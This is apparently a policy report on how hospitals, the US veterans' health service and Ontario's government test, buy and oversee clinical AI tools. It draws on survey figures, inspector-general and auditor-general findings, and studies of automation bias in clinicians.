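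The most recent national figures are from the 2024 survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used such models. Of these, 82% had checked accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. Nong's 61%, for the year before, seems to count something different from the 82%, which includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. By that count, the 2023 figure was already 80%. Few hospitals started checking between the two years, but those that already did some checking did more of it. The share that had checked all or most of their models, which is much closer to Nong's numbers, rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

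The differences between hospitals are larger than the change over time. The figures below are for 2024, and the three columns on checking appear to use the stricter count.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checked accuracy | Checked for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
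| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues also found more local checking at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. They attributed the second pattern to expertise, since building and testing a model take similar skills. The hospitals least likely to check a model are therefore often those that bought it, although they know least about how it was made. Epic's original model may have worked best at small hospitals with less seriously ill patients, but few of them are able to test it.

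All these figures are self-reported and probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences in traits such as size and ownership, but hospitals interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply. The questionnaire asked whether anyone had evaluated a model on data "from your hospital or health system", so one test at head office could count for every hospital in a chain. This may be why the for-profit figures are so high and so similar. A hospital could also answer yes after either a six-month silent trial or a brief look at a spreadsheet, even if it had not acted on a bad result. UCHealth's early comparison would have counted as a check, although it left the problem of late alerts unresolved.

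Money and expertise explain much of the pattern. Membership of a larger system, which can share a data team among many hospitals, makes a far bigger difference than the number of beds. Among independent hospitals, the share that checked accuracy slipped from 44% to 41% while it rose elsewhere, and it is hard to believe that their managers had simply become more careless. (Whether hospitals without such staff should have to validate models themselves is a separate question.)

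But a lack of resources does not fully explain why hospitals leave models unchecked. About a quarter of even the largest hospitals had not checked the accuracy of most of their models. Nong and colleagues found less checking among hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up than among those that predicted inpatients' risks. They suspected that hospitals mistakenly believed administrative tools were safer, a misjudgement of risk that a bigger budget would not correct.

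The survey did not measure attitudes directly, but its "don't know" answers come close. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive models gave that answer when asked whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy, 21% when asked about bias and 18% when asked about monitoring. On each question, at least 95% of hospitals either answered "don't know" or reported some checking, so hardly any said that they had checked nothing. An information officer who knows that a model is untested can ask for money to test it, but a "don't know" answer may mean that nobody at the hospital has thought to ask about testing.

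## The US veterans' health service: chat tools and AI scribes under different rules

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest health system in the United States, had to test its AI scribe and arrange human oversight before doctors used it. The scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The VA required neither step for two general-purpose chat tools, although staff were using them to draft similar notes. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, criticised the difference in June 2026. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) identified a risk to patients but did not document any case of harm.

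### Similar work, different treatment

VA built one of the chat tools, VA GPT, and gets the other, Copilot Chat, from Microsoft. Staff may enter patient information into both. A doctor might paste in a visit transcript, add a prompt asking for a clinical note, and copy the result into the patient's record. During the review neither tool could search the web, so their medical information was out of date. VA has since switched on web search in Copilot Chat.

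VA cannot measure how much clinical work staff do with these tools. Its two online discussion groups for AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, but many of them may have wanted help with emails. An app that two employees built for sharing prompts provides better evidence. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. It is not known how often colleagues used the prompts, and nobody at the centre reviewed them or the text they produced.

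| | AI scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical work | Drafts a note from a recorded visit | Draft notes and summaries from text that staff supply |
| Availability | Pilot | Staff across VA |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing before clinical use | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for errors | Required | No central process |
| Main safeguard | VA's oversight, plus the clinician's check | The clinician's check |

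VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that each user was responsible for the result. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. New text is harder to check. A reader can see where a web page came from, but an invented symptom in a draft note looks like the true sentences around it, and nothing in the note shows that a symptom was left out.

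The wording of a prompt can also change how often a model makes such errors, so each of the 79 clinical prompts was in effect a separate, untested product. The inspectors took more care when they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the originals.

### How classification switches safeguards on

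The scribe and the chat tools came under different rules because of one early decision about each. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) better known as M-25-21, requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, human health and safety. Agencies must presume that a use is high-impact if the output serves as such a basis in patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. An official who disagrees in a particular case must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

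When an AI use is classed as high-impact, the agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. OMB requires agencies to test a vendor's model even if they can't see inside it, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. Someone who took no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment, and whoever accepts the risk must sign for it. If the agency fails to meet the requirements, it must safely stop using the AI. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but only with a written justification and a new certification every year.

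Few of these duties apply below the threshold. This is sensible up to a point, since a tool that tidies up meeting minutes does not need an impact assessment. But officials classify a use before they have much evidence about it, and if they wrongly place it below the threshold, the mistake tends to go unnoticed because the monitoring that would reveal it is not required.

VA's decision not to class the chat tools as high-impact is hard to reconcile with its decision to class the scribe as high-impact, since both produce drafts for a clinician to check. In VA's defence, a draft note does not determine care by itself, and OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a decision without being a principal basis for it. A VA official quoted in Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* similarly said that clinicians use AI only "as a support tool" and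 that staff always make the decisions about care. But under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The next doctor may also prescribe from a note without having heard what the patient said.

Perhaps nobody classified note-writing with the chat tools as a separate use. Under M-25-21, agencies are to classify uses of AI, and a scribe has a built-in use, whereas staff decide what to use a chat tool for. Nextgov reports that VA's 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact. VA listed nothing in the category for uses that officials had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, so there is no sign that anyone considered the clinical prompts and formally exempted them.

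There was also pressure to move quickly. M-25-21 tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and one VA AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Moving quickly can reduce one risk, since staff without an approved tool may paste patient details into an unapproved one. But M-25-21 delegates risk to trained and accountable officials, while at VA much of it went to whoever was typing the prompt, which is what Kroll and colleagues mean by kicking the can. A clinician can check one note, but she can't test a prompt on a thousand notes or withdraw the tool from other hospitals.

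The scribe was still a pilot. M-25-21 lets agencies exempt small pilots from its minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them and staff follow the practices where they can. VA therefore applied the full safeguards to a tool it might have partly exempted, but not to the chat tools that were open to staff everywhere.

### How a missing label hides a pattern

VA already had a system for learning from mistakes, the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the Defense Department. The system receives about 180,000 staff reports of errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the form's list of causes had no entry for AI and VA could not tell which notes a chat tool had written.

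Suppose a popular prompt tends to leave blood thinners out of patient summaries. In Ohio, a surgeon relies on one of these summaries and the patient bleeds heavily, which the hospital reports as a surgical complication. In Texas, a doctor relying on another prescribes a painkiller that is dangerous with blood thinners. A pharmacist notices in time, and the hospital reports a medication near miss. Both reports are accurate, and both hospitals may remind staff to read records more carefully, but nobody can connect the two cases because neither report mentions the prompt. Even if the prompt caused a hundred incidents in a year, they would make up one in 1,800 reports, scattered across several categories.

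The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager may file an incident according to what happened to the patient and never record that a chat tool was involved. "It's very tricky," the AI lead said. "We don't have the best answer yet."

If AI-written notes carried a label, an analyst could check how many of the notes behind a group of incidents came from a chat tool. Labels would also show the total number of AI-written notes, which the analyst would need to compare error rates. If someone found a bad prompt, VA could trace the notes written with it and correct them. Without labels, those notes stay in patients' records, and other clinicians go on relying on them. However, a note that a doctor has half rewritten is hard to classify, and someone still has to notice errors such as a missing blood thinner.

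### The high-reliability programme and VA's response

VA had publicly committed to catching problems like this. In 2019 its health service, the Veterans Health Administration, set out to become an HRO. It began with 18 hospitals and later extended the programme to the rest. It adopted the five HRO principles and made zero harm to patients its goal. Hospitals introduced safety huddles and regular visits by executives to the wards, and encouraged any employee to "stop the line" if something looked unsafe. The National Center for Patient Safety, which helps hospitals investigate the causes of errors, had by then existed for two decades.

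Very little of this applied to the chat tools. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the officials who introduced them did not coordinate with the patient safety centre. The inspectors issued this warning in January because they thought the matter too serious to wait for the full report. Few officials were involved, as the health service's National AI Institute had three staff and worked informally with the chief AI officer's team. The safety centre's AI lead had secured one meeting with the digital health office, but further approaches had not led to a joint working group. In 2025 the centre had also asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the causes listed in the shared reporting system, but no formal decision followed.

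VA also had written warnings. Its July 2023 bulletin stated that generative AI "introduces new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' safety. The digital health office's guidance on the clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft when the inspectors cited it. The Joint Commission had published its AI guidance a month before the review began.

The safety centre showed the habits that HRO researchers recommend. It saw the problem early and asked for a way to track it, but it had no authority over the tools. Deference to expertise would have meant consulting the safety specialists before launch. (The inspectors did not assess the high-reliability programme, which may have made other parts of VA's care safer.)

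The outside warning had more effect. After January, VA gave the safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. It also planned a standard definition of AI safety errors, staff training on how to report them, and an AI category in the next update of the reporting system. In May the health service formally responded to the three recommendations in the draft report.

- Define which clinical uses of chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks. The health service agreed "in principle". It promised guidance on testing before deployment, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use.
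- Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to chat tools. The health service agreed, and promised initial and continuing quality checks for general-purpose tools in clinical use.
- Build AI into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report problems. The health service agreed. The safety centre had already written material for the launch of upcoming AI products.

The target date for all three is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning and a year after the deadline for agencies to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. VA OIG listed all three as open when it published the report in June. The reply does not suspend clinical use in the meantime.

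The promised penalties could make AI-related errors even harder to find. A doctor who may have misused a chat tool will have a reason not to mention it when a note turns out to be wrong, and the new AI category would then turn up as few reports as the old searches did. The category also works only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. VA has promised "transparency mechanisms" but has not said whether notes will carry a label.

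### How well clinicians catch the errors

*One note in three* (2026) observes that people are usually reassured about AI scribes on the grounds that a clinician signs every note. VA also relied on clinicians to check the output of its chat tools, but with much less to support them. Recent experiments on automation bias give some idea of how well this check works.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, first released in 2025, reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly gave some of them error-free advice and others advice with serious errors planted in it. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with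 flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical innovation. Their first choice of diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points. The planted errors lowered scores even though the physicians had AI training and were free to ignore the advice. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors do better without it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI. The 259 participants made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. When 125 of them saw inaccurate AI predictions, they decided less accurately than they did alone, giving more unnecessary treatment and missing more patients who needed it. For the other 134, the software withheld its inaccurate predictions. This partly restored their accuracy,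 but they still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did alone, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this effect.

Doctors and software can also make the same mistake independently, which makes automation bias easy to overestimate. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. With the suggestions visible, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched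 its error in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it, but also in 38.8% if the doctor could not. Only the 17-point difference could be due to deference, and the study was too small to rule out chance. (At least one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.)

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Few hospitals would keep a product that failed so often, so these figures show how strongly a wrong suggestion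 can sway a radiologist, not how much damage AI does in practice.

Studies without planted errors are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for examining lung tissue, in which accuracy rose overall with AI assistance and worsened in only 0.6% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where some doctors' patients used the chatbot and others' did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups of doctors' notes apart, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's opinions. At VA, however, the chat tool writes the draft, so the doctor starts from its words.

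The experiments suggest that clinicians catch some errors and miss others, and that much depends on how hard the output is to check. People defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor who has just seen a patient can compare the draft note with her memory. A summary of ten years of records is much harder to check, because the only thorough way is to read the records, which the summary was meant to avoid. Seventeen of VA's shared prompts were for summaries.

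Even for notes, checking takes time that clinics may not have. *For the record*, a review of note-taking software, cites research in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions are harder to spot. In a simulation, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note, which would be an hour and a half for a doctor with 20 patients. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have better software or simpler cases, or may be reading less carefully. An organisation that never audits its users' checking won't know which of these explanations is right.

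### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to a highly automated system, such as the person supposed to check its work, can end up taking the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments were giving them confusing information. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them short of practice.

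VA's clinicians have more control than those pilots had. They can rewrite a draft or decline to use the tool, and a doctor who pastes in a note without reading it deserves some of the blame for what follows. But she did not choose the model, and she can't see how a colleague's prompt has failed at another hospital. Blaming her alone also tends to end the investigation too soon, because the hospital then has little reason to examine the prompt, and the next doctor will use it unchanged.

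### How health care reports AI errors

Other American hospitals have the same difficulty seeing patterns. According to ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical technology, no central body in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to take reports of AI errors and near misses. The network, which dates from 1972, is free and confidential. When a hospital or clinician sends a report, ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate it and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

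ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The other 35% were unsure, which is notable because most respondents' jobs involve knowing about such errors. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national error rate.

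Fear of blame adds to the uncertainty. In 2026 ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first on its annual list of patient safety concerns, poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth, and a culture of blame eighth. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI advises fostering a just culture and encouraging staff to speak up about AI. This advice is consistent with Reason's work, but ECRI has a commercial interest in just culture because it bought The Just Culture Company in 2024.

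ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in a talk that by November 2026 ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, and urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. On 3 December ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help design the method.

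The contract probably won't cover general-purpose products such as Copilot Chat, which Microsoft does not sell as a medical device. Yet *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (Blum, 2026) reports that ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots, including Copilot, as the top health technology hazard of 2026. The voluntary network accepts reports about chatbots, but a clinician can send one only if she knows that a chatbot wrote the faulty passage.

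## Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers for doctors

The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to use. All 20 vendors it approved had produced notes with errors, some as serious as the wrong drug. The errors had little effect on the vendors' scores because accuracy counted for only 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. These findings come from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report that Shelley Spence, the province's independent Auditor General, published in May.

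### How the tender worked

Ontario's health ministry started the scribe programme to reduce doctors' paperwork. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the tender. It consulted the ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the doctors' professional association that helps doctors adopt digital tools. They wanted a list of vetted vendors that clinics could buy from at group prices. Clinics could still choose a scribe that was not on the list, or none at all.

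In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met the mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the vendors that had made this declaration out of 530. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to join the list.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
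| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note templates, languages, multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | | 405 |

Points for presence depended on things like local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the head office.

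To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their software on the recordings, sent back the notes and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Their comments on the 20 vendors that passed describe three kinds of error.

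- Nine systems invented content. Some notes recorded referrals to therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. The evaluators also found made-up statements that the patient was anxious or that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

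An invented "no masses found" is especially worrying because the next doctor may believe the patient was examined and decide not to repeat the examination.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a system makes mistakes. A system that got the drug wrong in the test might do so in one consultation in ten or one in a thousand. The test may well have made the systems look more accurate than they are. Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. Spence describes this as a risk and gives no evidence that any vendor did it. Twelve systems got a drug wrong on the same two recordings, perhaps because speech recognition handles that drug's name badly. A few more recordings could have shown whether this was the cause.

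### Why the errors did not affect the result

The tender set no minimum score for accuracy or any other second-stage criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias and still reached 407 points, well above the pass mark. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if the evaluators had given it zero for accuracy.

Two hypothetical bidders show how the weights could favour the less accurate product. Both receive 257 points, the approved vendors' average, for everything except accuracy and presence in Ontario.

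| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of notes (maximum 20) | 20 | 4 |
| Presence in Ontario (maximum 159) | 80 | 150 |
| Everything else (maximum 351) | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 357 | 411 |
| Result | Rejected | Approved |

Bidder A writes flawless notes but misses the pass mark by 14 points, while Bidder B would have passed even with zero for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have lost 159 points, the most a vendor could lose and still pass, so it would have needed full marks on everything else. The audit gives scores only for the approved vendors, so it does not show whether the tender turned away a more accurate product.

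A province may favour local companies because it wants to build up its own industry, or because a nearby vendor may be easier to reach when something breaks. But when scores are added together, the points a vendor gains for having a head office in Toronto can offset the points it loses for a wrong prescription. The weights reflected a risk appetite, as the threshold for an alert does.

The clinicians who read the notes recorded the problems, but their comments counted for at most 20 points in the scoring system. Clinicians could not fail a vendor for recording the wrong drug, and the audit mentions no requirement for vendors to fix the errors and repeat the test before joining the list.

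### Missing documents and vendors' promises

Vendors had to supply security documents or say when they could provide them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary paperwork, but 11 supplied none of the external audit reports or security certificates that the tender accepted, and five supplied no assessment of security threats or privacy risks. When a vendor did send an external audit report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered the risks of AI.

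Clinics could easily have got a different impression. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page that describes the list to buyers, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". The option of sending documents later may explain the discrepancy, but the page does not mention it. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) reports that when the list opened in 2025, OntarioMD's chief medical officer called it "a curated selection" and named documentation accuracy among the criteria developed with family doctors. This description was true, but it did not tell doctors how little accuracy counted in the selection.

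Supply Ontario also took the vendors' word that they stored and processed data in Canada. To assess bias, it asked them to describe their controls but did not ask for test results, although a scribe that misunderstands some accents will write worse notes for some patients. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two family doctors who use scribes and study health technology call this reliance on vendors' statements the audit's most significant finding. They want the province to correct the problem before making a much larger purchase, a shared patient-record system.

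Some vendor claims would have been easy to check. Giancola and Vescera, in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*, found that one approved vendor's website carried praise from two doctors who do not appear to be registered anywhere in Canada. Their photographs appeared on other websites under different names and occupations. The vendor did not answer the reporters' questions. The testimonials do not show how good the vendor's notes are, but they are a reason to doubt a process that depends so much on what vendors say about themselves.

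The audit found similar deference in the purchase of a facial-recognition service that will verify people's identities online. The vendor wrote in its 2022 test report that its test group of 214 people was "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. The ministry in charge of government technology did not challenge this limitation and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for better tests. It has since told Spence that it is introducing the service in phases, with testing on diverse users and an in-person alternative.

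### Doctors as the last check

OntarioMD told doctors to review every note, but the tender did not require AI scribes to include a step where doctors confirm they have done so. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes this as a common gap. Principles such as human oversight are widely accepted, but public bodies rarely turn them into requirements that a tender can specify.

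Spence recommended requiring doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the AI's notes. This would remind them of their duty to do so and leave a record that clinics could use to find unreviewed notes. But a doctor can click a button without reading the note, and even careful clinicians are subject to automation bias, so a confirmation step is a poor substitute for rejecting a scribe that gets drugs wrong. Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors to determine whether it could include the step in future purchases.

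### Civil servants' use of unapproved AI sites

The audit also examined AI use among Ontario's 55,000 civil servants. Their only approved generative AI website was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which kept what they typed within the government's secure environment. Between April and August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of their use of popular generative AI websites. Over roughly the same period, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI-related websites. The audit counts 244 of these as unsafe or unsecured because Microsoft's security software scored them five or less out of ten.

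The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they uploaded. The audit therefore documents a risk of exposing personal data, but not how much data staff exposed, if any. In an earlier case at an Ontario hospital, in September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool used by a former staff member recorded patient information discussed at a meeting, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

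The ministry tracked the use of Copilot Chat but set no target for it, and did not meet with senior officials to discuss why staff preferred other tools. An optional course on responsible AI use had been available since January 2024, but only 3% of staff had completed it by August 2025. When the federal government and British Columbia blocked one AI website in February 2025 over privacy and security concerns, Ontario sent its staff a warning and waited until March to block it.

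Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed this. "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use," he said, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The ministry's own data showed otherwise for 2025, though that may have changed since. The ministry reports that it has blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 monthly users, but Spence has not yet audited these figures. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Crawford also said the IT department would speak to staff who used unapproved sites. Blocking and reprimands may reduce the traffic on government computers, but staff may move the same work to their own phones unless managers also learn what the other tools did better.

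### The replies to the audit

Crawford defended the scribes mainly by saying that the errors had occurred in testing and not "in operational use with doctors". The faulty notes did describe simulated patients, but finding an error in a test protects patients only if the tester acts on it, and Supply Ontario still approved the products. Doctors were also using scribes by then. Crawford said the scribes were saving them five to seven hours a week, and Spence had recently asked her doctor to check the transcript of her visit.

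A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians used a scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm. This is somewhat reassuring, because frequent and obvious harm would probably have led to complaints. It is weaker evidence against occasional harm, because incident reports may not mention the scribe, which is also a problem at the US veterans' health service.

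Others objected that the tests were old. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) quotes the consultant Will Falk, who said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 invented content, and that the audit did not assess current use. Newer models are very likely more accurate. But if the software has changed that much, the 2024 test is also poor evidence that today's versions belong on the approved list, which runs until April 2028. Repeating the test with new recordings would settle the matter better than either side's argument. The audit recommends that Supply Ontario obtain new security reports from vendors every year, but does not call for a yearly accuracy test.

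Falk also argued that doctors without approved scribes would turn to consumer tools that nobody manages. The hospital breach and the civil servants' habits support this claim. It is a good argument for having an approved list, but it does not justify giving accuracy so little weight in choosing the tools on it.

Many doctors felt that the audit had ignored their part in the process. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), the president of the Canadian Medical Association compares a scribe to a medical student whose notes the doctor must correct. Some doctors repeat important details aloud or spell out drug names to help the software. One geriatrician who always reviews his notes called his scribe highly accurate, but it had once written that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected it immediately, which supports the doctors'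 claim that review works, but the error shows why review remains necessary. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, are less confident that clinical review guarantees accuracy, and urge patients to refuse scribes.

Doctors can more easily spare time to check an AI scribe's notes if the scribe saves them a lot of time, but estimates of the savings differ widely. OntarioMD had earlier reported that doctors spent 70% to 90% less time on paperwork, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Glauser cites a study of five American academic medical centres in which scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation for every eight hours of patient care. That would be 80 minutes in a week with 40 hours of patient care, far below Crawford's five to seven hours. Savings may vary by setting, but a clinic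 that expects to gain most of a working day may book extra patients into the time its doctors need for checking.

Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations addressed to it. It has added a requirement for annual security reports to the current contracts, will require bias test results in future AI purchases, and will "consider" live demonstrations. It refused to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough weight.

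That argument has some force for security and privacy, which together accounted for 223 of the 530 points (42%). But external audit reports, which would have allowed evaluators to verify the vendors' claims, were worth only 20 of those points, and the threat and privacy assessments were worth another 10. The argument is weak for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on the vendor's own declaration that its notes were comprehensive.

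Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which could matter more than the weights. If the tender had required 14 out of 20 for accuracy, Bidder B would have failed no matter how many offices it had in Ontario. But in its reply, the agency described the minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and did not promise one for accuracy.

A later national programme shows that buyers can ask more of vendors without deterring them or doctors. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year AI scribe licence. The programme built on Ontario's work, but its advisory group helped test the products and watched live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the tool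 as valuable to their practice, though this does not measure how accurate its notes are.

### How other public bodies buy AI

Ontario tested its scribes more thoroughly than many public bodies test the AI they buy. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. The cities bought AI under rules written for all goods and services, including pencils and school buses. Their software reviews typically covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but not whether the product worked, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk of wrong answers.

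Even cities that asked for performance figures often did not know how to judge them. A privacy manager said her department needed someone with the technical skill to say what accuracy and error rates were acceptable. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so buyers could not compare the results. Ontario made the results comparable by giving every vendor the same recordings, but nobody had decided beforehand how many errors, or which ones, should disqualify a scribe.

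Such a decision also needs someone with the authority to enforce it. In one city that required an AI review before any purchase, an official asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and rejected the product when the vendor said this was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Ontario's clinical evaluators were in a similar position. Bank regulators require that reviewers be able to block or restrict a vendor's model.

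Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the product, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city that struggled to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Some employees monitored the product themselves. Hana, an IT analyst, and her colleagues devised their own measures for a gunshot-detection system because the vendor gave them no results or guidance on how to evaluate it. Others thought monitoring was the vendor's job, even though a vendor has little incentive to publish bad results.

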